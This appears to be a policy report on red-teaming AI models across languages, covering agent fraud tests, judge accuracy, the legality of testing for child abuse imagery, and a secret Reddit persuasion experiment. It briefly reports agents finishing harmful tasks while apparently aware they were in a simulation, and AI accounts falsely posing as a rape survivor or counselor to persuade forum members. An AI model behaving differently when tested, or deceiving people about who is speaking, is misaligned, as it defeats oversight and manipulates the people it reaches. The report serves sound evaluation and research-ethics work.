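All the tools were fake, so the testers could let an agent carry out a harmful task to see whether it would finish. For example, an agent could go through the steps of transferring stolen money, but no real money would move. In English, however, at least two runs of one model and five of the other contained signs that the agent knew it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity while warning that such exercises should be used responsibly. Testers can't tell whether it would have done the same with real tools.

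Each language had 156 tasks. One agent passed between about 33% and 57% of them, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. The weaker agent averaged 23%, but its failures in the other 77% weren't necessarily harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools a task required. In English, these other failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks. The French team, which ran a variation of the test, suggests measuring how often agents complete malicious tasks and how often their tool calls work, which would distinguish agents that do harm from agents that can't use their tools properly.

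English did slightly better than the other languages overall, but that held for only one of the two agents. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 7.7 percentage points either way. Each combination of language and model had only one run.

Translation caused more trouble here than in the chat tests because the agents' tools contained code. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but left it unchanged in the tool's records, the agent might fail to find the customer. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches sometimes broke the tools despite manual checks. The mismatches may therefore account for some of the difference between languages.

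The two automated judges' verdicts differed from people's more often than those of the judge in the chat tests, although the models and tasks were different. Depending on the language, the first judge's verdicts differed in 15% to 36% of cases and the second's in 23% to 41%. The second judge officially supported only English. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Judges were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while human annotators failed it for starting. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators, so correcting every language for leniency would make the Mandarin results less accurate.

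### Permission, omitted harms and stored outputs

IMDA had agreements with the model companies but hasn't published the terms, so readers can't tell whether the companies waived any of their usage rules, limited what IMDA could keep, or had a say over publication. IMDA warned participants that the testing platform might remove questions that seemed to violate usage policies, so some filters apparently stayed on.

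For the chat tests, the government bodies could run the models themselves under the models' licences. Vij and colleagues mention no separate permission from Mistral or Google in their main text. Australia also drew on people outside government, including researchers from a university institute and organizations such as Harmony Intelligence, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). An authorization for a joint exercise therefore has to cover each member's contractors.

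Permission matters more in the agent tests, because one of the two agents ran on a closed model whose developer would normally control access. Seah and colleagues don't name the model or mention the developer's consent in the main text on fraud and leakage, so readers can't check whether the institutes had that consent, though they may well have.

IMDA chose bias because most existing tests concentrated on North America and Western Europe. Seah and colleagues chose fraud and leaks because criminals already use AI for fraud and companies increasingly let agents handle personal data. These are good reasons for including those harms, but none of the accounts explains why the exercises on bias, chat and fraud left out mass-casualty weapons or sexual abuse material. The most likely reason is that hundreds of volunteers and nine teams in different jurisdictions can share a stereotype or a fake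 bank transfer far more safely than instructions for a weapon.

Choosing milder harms also made publication easier. IMDA printed many biased exchanges with English translations and a warning about offensive material, and it plans to build benchmarks from the data. Vij and colleagues released their prompts and printed sample replies, some shortened.

Much less information is available about the unpublished replies. IMDA restricted access to the annotators' spreadsheet, and the Canadian team chose its translation software partly to keep the prompts secure. IMDA doesn't specify how long it would keep the flagged replies or who could use them later. Neither do Vij and colleagues or Seah and colleagues in the main text of their papers on the chat and fraud tests.

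### Applying the results to other models and harms

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned against using its chat and cybersecurity tests to decide whether a system was unsafe or ready for release. The warning is sensible, particularly for severe harms. Developers may add filters for biological weapons that do nothing about stereotypes, so a model could fail often on bias and rarely on weapons. Conversely, a model that protects an invented password in Korean might still answer a dangerous biology question in Korean.

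The chat tests ended by February 2025 and covered only models available by then. Zhang and colleagues' later results suggest that the ranking of languages may have changed since.

A company planning to test its assistant for fraud in Swahili could save work by starting with the public prompts. It could run them on its current model in both languages and have Swahili speakers grade the replies without seeing the judge's scores. It would still need to write most of its fraud prompts itself, because the set has only 100 prompts for all non-violent crimes, including money laundering and tax evasion.

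## When generating the content is itself a crime

The international exercises avoided child sexual abuse material. For a company that wants to test its own model for it, the legal risk is a bigger problem than confidentiality. In many countries, making such an image is a crime even if a computer generated every part of it, and keeping it may be a second crime. The developer's consent to the testing doesn't make either act legal.

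Consent can defeat a hacking charge, as in penetration testing. Fraud offences usually depend on dishonesty or on what someone plans to do with a message, so a tester who shows a scam message only to the evaluation's judge probably hasn't committed fraud. But making or possessing a child sexual abuse image is itself a crime. Legislatures banned these images to protect children, including those whose photographs a model may have learned from, and the model's owner can't waive that protection.

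In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers realistic fake photographs as well as real ones. English courts have treated downloading an image as making it, because downloading creates a new copy, so typing a prompt that produces an image would very probably count too. The courts require the person to know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A tester who expected the safeguards to hold might therefore be able to argue that she lacked this knowledge the first time the safeguards failed. That argument would be much weaker the second time, and measuring a failure rate takes many attempts.

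The 1978 Act has a defence for people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this in court. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) claims that criminal liability means developers can't test at all. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) more cautiously describes companies as either legally blocked or facing significant legal risk. The memorandum is probably closer to the truth, but few companies would risk prosecution to find out whether the defence covers them.

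### The UK's technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defence to certain offences. So far, this technology testing defence exists only in outline. Before a tester can rely on it, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations and the Secretary of State must authorize the tester.

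The Act defines technology testing activities by their purpose. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as a police laboratory might do with a seized program. The other is to test whether people could use a technology to create such material, as a red team does with a general-purpose model. Prohibited material means anything in relation to which someone could commit one of the listed offences.

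The definition includes activities "in connection with" a test, which probably covers storing an output and having a Swahili speaker grade it. A developer that finds a weakness may also want to train a filter on the images from the test, but that doesn't obviously serve either purpose, because both concern what a technology can create. Checking that the repaired model no longer produces such images would easily fit.

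The regulations may attach conditions to authorizations or let the Secretary of State set them. They may allow the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization and to charge fees that recover the scheme's costs. They may also create criminal offences, punishable by a fine, for breaking the conditions.

The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose the defence. If so, she could be charged with making the images because of a storage mistake, and that charge carries up to ten years in prison. Before they apply, testers will want the regulations to settle this.

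Section 111 lets ministers create a defence through regulations, but as of November 2026 they don't appear to have made any. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in May, describes the defence only as a delegated power. Ministers could authorize individual testers with little public notice, because authorizations need no parliamentary procedure, but an authorization would provide no defence without the regulations. Unless ministers have made regulations that went unnoticed, a British red team that generated this material would be in the same legal position as before the Act.

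### Which offences the defence could cover

Section 112 lists the offences for which regulations can provide a defence. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, similar to the one for England and Wales.

| Material | Listed offences in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic fakes | Making, distributing and possessing them |
| Other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Possessing them |
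| Tools made or adapted to generate either kind of image | Making, adapting, possessing and supplying them |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them, and creating or requesting fake ones |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |
| Pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing or publishing it |
| Advice on sexually abusing children | Possessing it |
| Obscene articles | Publishing them |
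| Indecent messages | Sending them over a public network |

Some of these offences cover text, so a chat model's written answer could count as an item containing advice on abusing children. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote to another peer that the government had widened its original proposal, partly to allow tests of whether models give advice on grooming. The offence of sending indecent messages could also apply if a test system sends a reply over the internet to a grader working from home.

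The list contains no terrorism or hate-speech offences. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be a crime to make or possess a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes academic research and journalism. A company's red team might also have a reasonable excuse, but it would have to argue that its work qualifies. The main offences of stirring up hatred mostly depend on publishing material or planning to, so testers who keep the output to themselves are less likely to commit them.

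Ministers can change the list by regulations, again with Parliament's approval. The UK government wanted this power so that the list could keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. The power is already needed, because section 107 of the Act creates another offence involving pornographic images that section 112 doesn't mention.

The offence concerning image-generating tools was not yet in force in August 2026. It will carry up to five years in prison. The UK government says it targets offenders who optimize models to create illegal images and won't criminalize AI developers. But a red team might retrain a copy of its own model to test what a determined offender could do with it, and that copy could count as a tool adapted to create illegal images, whatever the team's reasons.

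If a company commits this offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person commits it too. A manager's signature on the scope document, which protects the tester in ordinary red-teaming, could therefore become evidence against the manager.

### Why testing is optional

The government said it was leaving the details to regulations mainly because the conditions would be technical, AI was changing quickly, and ministers needed to be able to authorize new testers promptly. It wanted the option of fines for authorized testers who seriously breached safety conditions. It also planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design measures to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

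These are sensible reasons for keeping the technical rules out of the Act, but testers are still waiting for rules they can use, even though Parliament has accepted the principle.

To argue that the problem was urgent, the government cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, compared with 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report refers to a webpage, which may contain one image or many, and the total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period. But the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

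The Internet Watch Foundation supported the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) and warned that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. An excerpt of that story in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* includes a demand for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision", but Section 111 contains no such duty.

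Campaigners have a point, because an optional defence mostly helps companies that already want to test. A company that never tests saves money and has no failures to explain. But requiring every developer to test would multiply the number of places that produce and hold the material, and a small company selling an image tool may be poor at securing it.

A narrower duty would avoid much of that risk. Developers could be required to submit tools that can produce realistic images to an authorized tester such as the IWF, which would do the testing and keep the results. This would probably be better than letting developers choose whether to test or requiring all of them to do so. It would need enough authorized testers to handle the work, including people who can write and judge tests in the languages the tools accept.

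### US federal law after *Anderegg*

According to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), US federal law does not protect people who test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. A state safe harbor like the one OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends would not exempt testers from federal law either.

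On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg*, a ruling that might seem to help testers. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing sexual images of children that he had allegedly made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and with sending such material to a minor.

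The judges thought two Supreme Court decisions required their ruling. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the main arguments for treating virtual images of children like images of real ones. The government had conceded that none of the images in the case depicted a real child.

The ruling gives a red team almost no protection. It covers possession at home, but a tester works in a company's office and produces the images as well as possessing them. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remained in place. In El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University points out that the ruling doesn't protect people who produce the images, download them or take them out of the house. The ruling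 also may not last, since two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the 2002 decision. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that the argument isn't available in the UK, because the constitutional protection behind the ruling has no real counterpart there.

It would be unwise to plan a test around the alternative argument that the images are not legally obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious scientific value taken as a whole. The experiment may well have scientific value, but a court could easily decide that the image itself has none. Images that use an identifiable child's likeness also come under stricter laws that don't require obscenity.

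Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for testing. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not work at scale.

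As with companies' own safe harbors, the main worry is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. This would make impostors easier to identify and could cover a native speaker hired to grade replies in her language. But it would leave out the independent researchers who most need protection from companies that don't want their products tested.

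None of three recent bills clearly solves the problem. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would encourage developers to find and remove illegal images from training data (Senator Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), the bill's immunity is civil and applies to developers that follow a voluntary framework for screening data. It would not protect someone who prompts a finished model.

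The second bill does include protection from criminal charges, but for cloud companies that store this material for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The bill had passed one chamber by May 2026.

The third is the SAFE AI Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026). It would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates such material and require NIST to produce benchmarks and tests. PolicyRisk's summary, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), mentions no immunity for testers. If the bill passed without such immunity, NIST would have to find a way to test for the material without anyone unlawfully making it.

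### The EU ban

From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI to create child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The original Act, passed in 2024, doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. If that exclusion covers the new ban, as seems likely, a red team could test an unreleased model without breaching the AI Act, but would have less protection when testing a live product.

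The exclusion doesn't protect anyone from national criminal law. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalize producing and possessing child sexual abuse images, including some realistic images of children who don't exist. Under its preamble, states may provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, but they don't have to. Testers in France and Poland may therefore have different defences for the same test. The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in 2024, so anyone planning such a test should check the current rules in each country involved.

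### Political and extremist text in Germany and Thailand

Nearly every government that regulates child sexual abuse images agrees that they are harmful. Governments disagree much more about political and religious speech, so testers can break the law in one country by generating text that people in another may publish freely.

Germany's criminal code prohibits incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial and the use of symbols of banned organizations, including Nazi ones. Many of these offences depend on the act being public. Holocaust denial, for instance, is a crime if done publicly or at a meeting in a way that could disturb the peace. Producing hateful material to distribute it can also be a crime. For most of these offences, the code exempts material that serves research, teaching or civic education.

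Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code makes it a crime to defame, insult or threaten the king, the queen, the heir or the regent, punishable by three to fifteen years in prison. It has no express exception for research.

Thai law also applies to such acts abroad. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, translated parts of a banned biography of the king into Thai and posted them online while living in Colorado. The Thai authorities arrested him when he visited the country in 2011, and a court sent him to prison, though he later received a royal pardon. Unlike Gordon, testers don't publish their translations, but the case should still worry anyone who translates prompts about the monarchy.

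Suppose a company tests whether its assistant will insult the Thai king in Thai and deny the Holocaust in German. The prompt writer lives in Berlin, the server is in Virginia, and the grader lives in Bangkok.

| Place | Insult to the Thai king | Holocaust denial |
|---|---|---|
| Author in Berlin | Little risk in Germany, some risk if she later visits Thailand | Probably lawful if the replies stay within the team, riskier if she publishes them |
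| Server in Virginia | The First Amendment generally protects the text | The First Amendment generally protects the text |
| Grader in Bangkok | Serious risk, especially if she copies or forwards the reply | No comparable Thai offence |

The grader faces the greatest danger, although she wrote neither the prompt nor the reply. Her job normally includes quoting the reply in a report, sending it to a second grader and discussing it with the prompt's author. A prosecutor could treat any of these as spreading an insult to the king. If she only read the text and marked it as unsafe, that would be hard to describe as insulting him.

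The company could send the Thai replies to a Thai speaker in another country. She may have relatives in Thailand or plan to return, so the company should explain the risk before she sees anything and let her decline without penalty. A scope document for this test needs to list where the author, the server and the grader are, and which of them can access each category of output.

Applying the strictest country's law to everyone is a good rule for child sexual abuse images, because the harm is serious and little of value is lost. For political speech, it would let any government with a harsh enough law prevent people in other countries from testing how a model treats that government's critics. It would be better to let each person handle only what is lawful and reasonably safe for her, even though this makes the test slower and more expensive.

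Once it exists, the British defence would also cover only the listed UK offences. If an authorized tester in London used a server in Virginia and a grader in Nairobi, the authorization would not protect anyone from American or Kenyan law. The tester would probably have to keep the whole test in the UK and find Swahili speakers there, which is harder than hiring them in Kenya or Tanzania.

Moving the test abroad wouldn't reliably free a British company from UK law either. The new offence on image-generating tools, for example, will cover acts abroad by UK nationals and by companies incorporated in England.

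### Testing without making the material

Companies that can't lawfully generate the material test something related to it instead. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from the Technology Coalition, an industry group, advises them to use lawful substitutes and to include several languages. It acknowledges that the law limits what testing can reveal.

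Testers can check the component concepts separately, using lawful images. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children, suggests that a model that can draw both children and nude adults should be treated as capable of combining them. Since most general-purpose image models can draw children, the result will often depend on whether the model can draw nude adults.

This works best as a warning about an unprotected model. It doesn't show whether the finished product would refuse the illegal request, so two products with very different filters could get the same result.

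Passing the test is not fully reassuring either. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine concepts to produce a child wearing glasses. Developers may therefore remove most of the relevant images without removing the ability. The experiment used a harmless combination, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen with illegal ones.

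Testers can study filters in a similar way. Suppose a filter blocks a request in Swahili only if it detects both that the person described is a child and that the request is sexual. It detects 95% of the descriptions of children in harmless tests, and 90% of the sexual requests in separate tests that use lawful requests about adults.

If those rates also held for illegal requests, the filter would miss the child in 5% of them and the sexual meaning in 10%. It would let through 15% of the requests (5% + 10%) if the two kinds of mistake never coincided, and 10% if they coincided as often as possible. The separate tests can't narrow that range. The assumption that the rates stay the same is also generous and may be wrong, because people seeking illegal images often disguise what they want.

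A developer can come closer to testing whether a system would produce illegal images by disconnecting the image generator and sending requests only to the filter in front of it. This records which requests the filter would block, without generating any images. But it doesn't show whether the generator would have produced something illegal from the requests that got through, or whether a later filter would have caught it.

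A request could count as a criminal attempt even if it produces no image. OpenAI wants states to clarify the law on attempts involving this material. A tester who has deliberately made it impossible to produce an image has a good argument that she wasn't attempting to make one. She should still get legal advice before sending the first request.

Chat models are harder to test this way because the model that decides whether to refuse also writes the answer. Testers could cut off every reply after a few words, which would often be enough to recognise a refusal but too little to contain useful advice. But they would miss replies that begin with a warning and then help, a pattern that misled the judge in the international exercise.

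For fake intimate images of adults, a better substitute is to use photographs of adult volunteers who agree to this use, because the English offence depends on the person depicted not consenting. The volunteers need to know what the model may produce and who will see it. A model that recognises celebrities might still treat a famous person's photograph differently from a volunteer's.

Some developers rely on partners with legal permission to handle the material. When a Thorn model performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from such partners, which slows their work. Thorn's David Rust-Smith told Mithani that the organization would do more red-teaming if it were clearer which parts were legally risky. Partners also need people who understand the language being tested, because without them they can check text much less reliably than images.

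A lawful test can produce illegal material by accident. The Technology Coalition says companies must report such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or the relevant authority, and it recommends agreeing on the procedure before testing starts. US companies also have to preserve what they report for a year, so a tester who deletes an image immediately may cause the company to violate that requirement.

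The coalition has created a standard reporting template that identifies material from red-teaming. Investigators can see from the template that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps them decide which reports to examine first.

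## How an evaluation differs from a deployment experiment

Suppose the company testing its assistant for fraud in Swahili has collected 30 usable messages and wants to know whether they would fool anyone. It could ask its Swahili readers, or it could run a deployment experiment by texting the messages to 1,000 strangers in Mombasa and counting the replies. The experiment would measure the danger more directly, but the company would be sending scam messages to real people, as a fraudster does.

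Four questions help to tell the two kinds of test apart:

1. Does the output reach people outside the team?
2. Did those people consent?
3. Can the testers undo the effect?
4. Who had to approve the test?

A test is an evaluation if its output never leaves the team. The team includes graders, translators and contractors who know what they are handling and have agreed to the programme's rules.

Once the output reaches anyone else, the other three answers determine how much justification the test needs. Consent has to cover the exposure itself. A woman who accepted her phone company's terms hasn't agreed to receive a scam message written to see whether she falls for it. The company can delete its copy of the message and refund her money, but she may stop trusting real messages from her bank. The developer can't consent for her, and sending her the message may be a crime even if the company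 plans to pay her back.

### Two tests built on one forum

Two studies of AI persuasion used the same Reddit forum, r/ChangeMyView, which has about four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", which researchers can use to measure persuasion.

According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company collected existing posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. After 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI estimated that a reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply.

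The AI replies went to the evaluators, not the forum, so they couldn't mislead the people who wrote the posts. OpenAI doesn't mention asking the posters for permission or getting an ethics review. It did have an agreement with Reddit to train models on the site's content, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Studies of this kind often don't mention ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the studies examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

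A team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the live forum for four months between November 2024 and March 2025, according to its anonymous draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The software dropped posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on successful replies imitated the forum's style.

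For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winner went online after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478, or 45%. Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies in the forum's style 9%. The human baseline was about 3%.

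Using personal profiles was the most intrusive part of the experiment and made little measurable difference, although the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand. The 95% confidence intervals for personalized and generic replies overlap almost completely (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%).

The gap between the two studies' headline scores doesn't show that AI is more persuasive on a live forum, because the scores measure different things. OpenAI's percentile is the chance that one AI reply beats one human reply, and its human replies had already proved persuasive. The Zurich team placed its personalized replies in the 99th percentile of users by ranking the AI's average success rate among individual users' averages.

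### What the Zurich team had permission to do

The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. In their announcement to members, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators say that the researchers didn't contact them beforehand and that they would have refused if asked. The researchers acknowledged breaking the rule and apologized, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

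Some of the comments also lied about who was writing them, with accounts claiming to be a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A grader applying an ordinary content policy might well pass such a comment, since a model may write a fictional survivor's story for a novel or a training exercise. On the forum, real people took the story as testimony and may have changed their minds because of it. Reviewing the text alone could not catch this deception, because the harm came largely from who readers thought was speaking.

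The draft claims approval from the university's ethics committee, but the committee gave only recommendations, which had no legal force. According to the university's account, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It said that participants "should be informed as much as possible" and that the researchers should fully comply with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch learned that the researchers did not follow these recommendations.

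According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had authorized to personalized arguments, without consulting the commission first. A red-team tester who changed her methods this way would be working outside her scope, even if the original authorization was sound.

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its response before telling members on 26 April, so the people who had argued with the accounts went weeks longer without knowing. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It said it couldn't block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important.

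Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks. She wrote on Bluesky that the experiment was one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, since people may stop debating there if they suspect that their opponents are bots. The university's assessment appears to have concentrated on harm to individuals, such as trauma. It is a poor guide to the harm Gilbert describes, which affects members who never spoke to one of the accounts.

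Reddit also made formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. An official considering an investigation told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible breaches of data protection law, particularly the profiling of users. The team then dropped the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

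None of this undid the experiment. The moderators locked the comments but left them visible so that members could see what the accounts had told them. Deleting the comments would have removed the evidence without changing anyone's opinion back.

### Studies that ask people first

Researchers can also show AI output to outsiders who have agreed to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, later updated) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers recruited adults through the research website Prolific and paid them about £12 an hour.

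In the first three experiments, participants rated a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Other participants had a neutral conversation for comparison. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

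All participants gave informed consent, although the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People can therefore consent even when researchers conceal some information. Participants knew they were in a study and could end the conversation after the second exchange. The forum's members didn't know there was a study, so they couldn't choose to leave it.

The work had approval from a research ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and from the Research Assurance Board at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work. AISI's approval matters because an organization that normally tests models needs some way to recognise when a test has turned into research on people.

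The effects had mostly faded among the participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But the effects faded rather than reversed, and even a small average can include people who changed their minds considerably.

Participants can also keep believing a false claim after the study ends. They could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate information. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Researchers who expose people to false claims should therefore correct each one before the session ends, because participants are unlikely to correct the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues don't describe such a correction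 in their main text.

### Three borderline cases

The four questions give mixed answers for many ordinary tests.

| Test | Does it reach outsiders? | Did they consent? | Can the testers undo it? | Who approves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version for 1% of users | Yes | To the product's terms, but rarely to a trial | They can withdraw the version but not its replies | Usually the company alone |
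| A bounty on a public product | Normally no | The tester volunteers | Mostly, if the tester keeps the output private | The developer |
| Harmful text for paid readers from a minority-language community | It depends on the readers' role | Yes, if they know what they will read | Only partly | The programme, and an ethics board if it studies the readers' reactions |

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a limited group before everyone else. According to the *Deep research System Card*, OpenAI first released its research agent to Pro subscribers, after safety testing and governance reviews, and tested it further before widening access. A staged release is more cautious than releasing to everyone at once, but it is still a deployment. If the company uses the first group to learn about harm, it is a deployment experiment.

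Developers do learn about safety from deployment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 improved on an older model both in internal experiments and in comparisons from live use. Companies usually approve such releases under their own rules. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), for example, stated that the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or below once safeguards were in place, and that rule does not mention an outside ethics committee.

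A release to a small percentage of users can reach many people but still miss a problem in a language that few of them use. Suppose a product has 10 million users, of whom 0.5% write in Javanese. A release to 1% of users reaches 100,000 people, including about 500 who write in Javanese. If each of those 500 has one conversation in Javanese and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations in that language could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a full release would produce about 300 harmful conversations if each of the 50,000 users who write in Javanese had one conversation.

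The Javanese speakers in the first group would therefore bear a risk, and the company would learn little about it from them. An evaluation with a few thousand Javanese prompts would provide more evidence without exposing anyone outside the team, so it should come first.

It also matters whether the company creates a danger to users in order to measure it. A company can acceptably release software by giving 1% of users a version that has passed its tests and watching for surprises. If it weakens the safeguards for 1% of users to count the extra harmful replies, it is experimenting on those users, even if the release has the same size and terms of service. That experiment would need specific consent, and most companies would do better to run it as an evaluation.

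A bounty is easier to classify. It can be an evaluation even though the product is public, because the harmful reply normally goes only to the tester who sought it, and she is working within the developer's rules. The classification changes if the product posts replies publicly, sends messages or learns from its users, because a successful attack may then affect customers. It also changes if the tester publishes the output to prove that she succeeded.

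The paid readers are graders, and part of the team, if they judge whether a text meets the programme's definition of incitement. If the programme measures whether the text makes them angrier at their neighbours, they are research participants, even if the contract, pay and text are the same. Such a study needs an independent ethics review because the programme is trying to produce the effect that makes the text harmful.

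Consent is also harder to obtain in a small community. The programme may depend on one of the few people who read the language well, and that person may need the money. She should be told in her own language which group the texts attack, how severe they are and whether they contain false claims about local people, and she should be able to stop without losing pay for completed work. Even then, she can consent only for herself, and an invented rumour about a local leader could, if it got out, affect people who never heard of the test. The ChangeMyView moderators made the same point about their forum: "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals".

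Asking a local organization to review the study would help, but the organization may represent one side of the dispute the texts are about. The programme could ask more than one group and tell each reader who had objected.

### Whether only field trials measure real effects

The Zurich team's main defence was that no other method would have answered its question. Earlier persuasion studies used controlled settings and paid participants who knew researchers were watching them. People may behave differently when they argue about a topic they chose, in a place where they normally argue. According to this argument, society can learn how dangerous persuasive AI is only by testing it in those places.

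The premise about measurement is largely right, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of it. Their participants chose to join, and people who would refuse such conversations might react differently. They also say that a 14-minute conversation, the median length in their first three experiments, is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. OpenAI's test is even less like ordinary life, because evaluators graded how persuasive a reply seemed rather than whether it changed anyone's mind.

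But the Zurich experiment had problems too. ChangeMyView members ask strangers to challenge their opinions, which few people do elsewhere. A delta shows only that someone was willing to say in public that day that their view had changed, and nobody checked months later whether the change had lasted. The researchers lost more than half of their posts to deletion. The draft also doesn't state whether the human comments in the baseline came from the same filtered set of posts as the AI comments. If they didn't, some of the difference may be due to which posts the AI answered.

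Some conclusions did depend on the live setting. The team reports that forum members never raised concerns that its accounts were using AI, which a closed test could not have discovered. This doesn't establish how well the platform could detect such accounts. By the time of the disclosure, Reddit's administrators had removed some of the team's accounts for breaking the site's terms.

Experiments with consent can also be more realistic than the argument assumes. The donation experiment measured what people did with real money, and the follow-up measured opinions up to ten months later. The participants had signed up, so the researchers could contact them again and learn more about lasting effects than the researchers in the secret study did.

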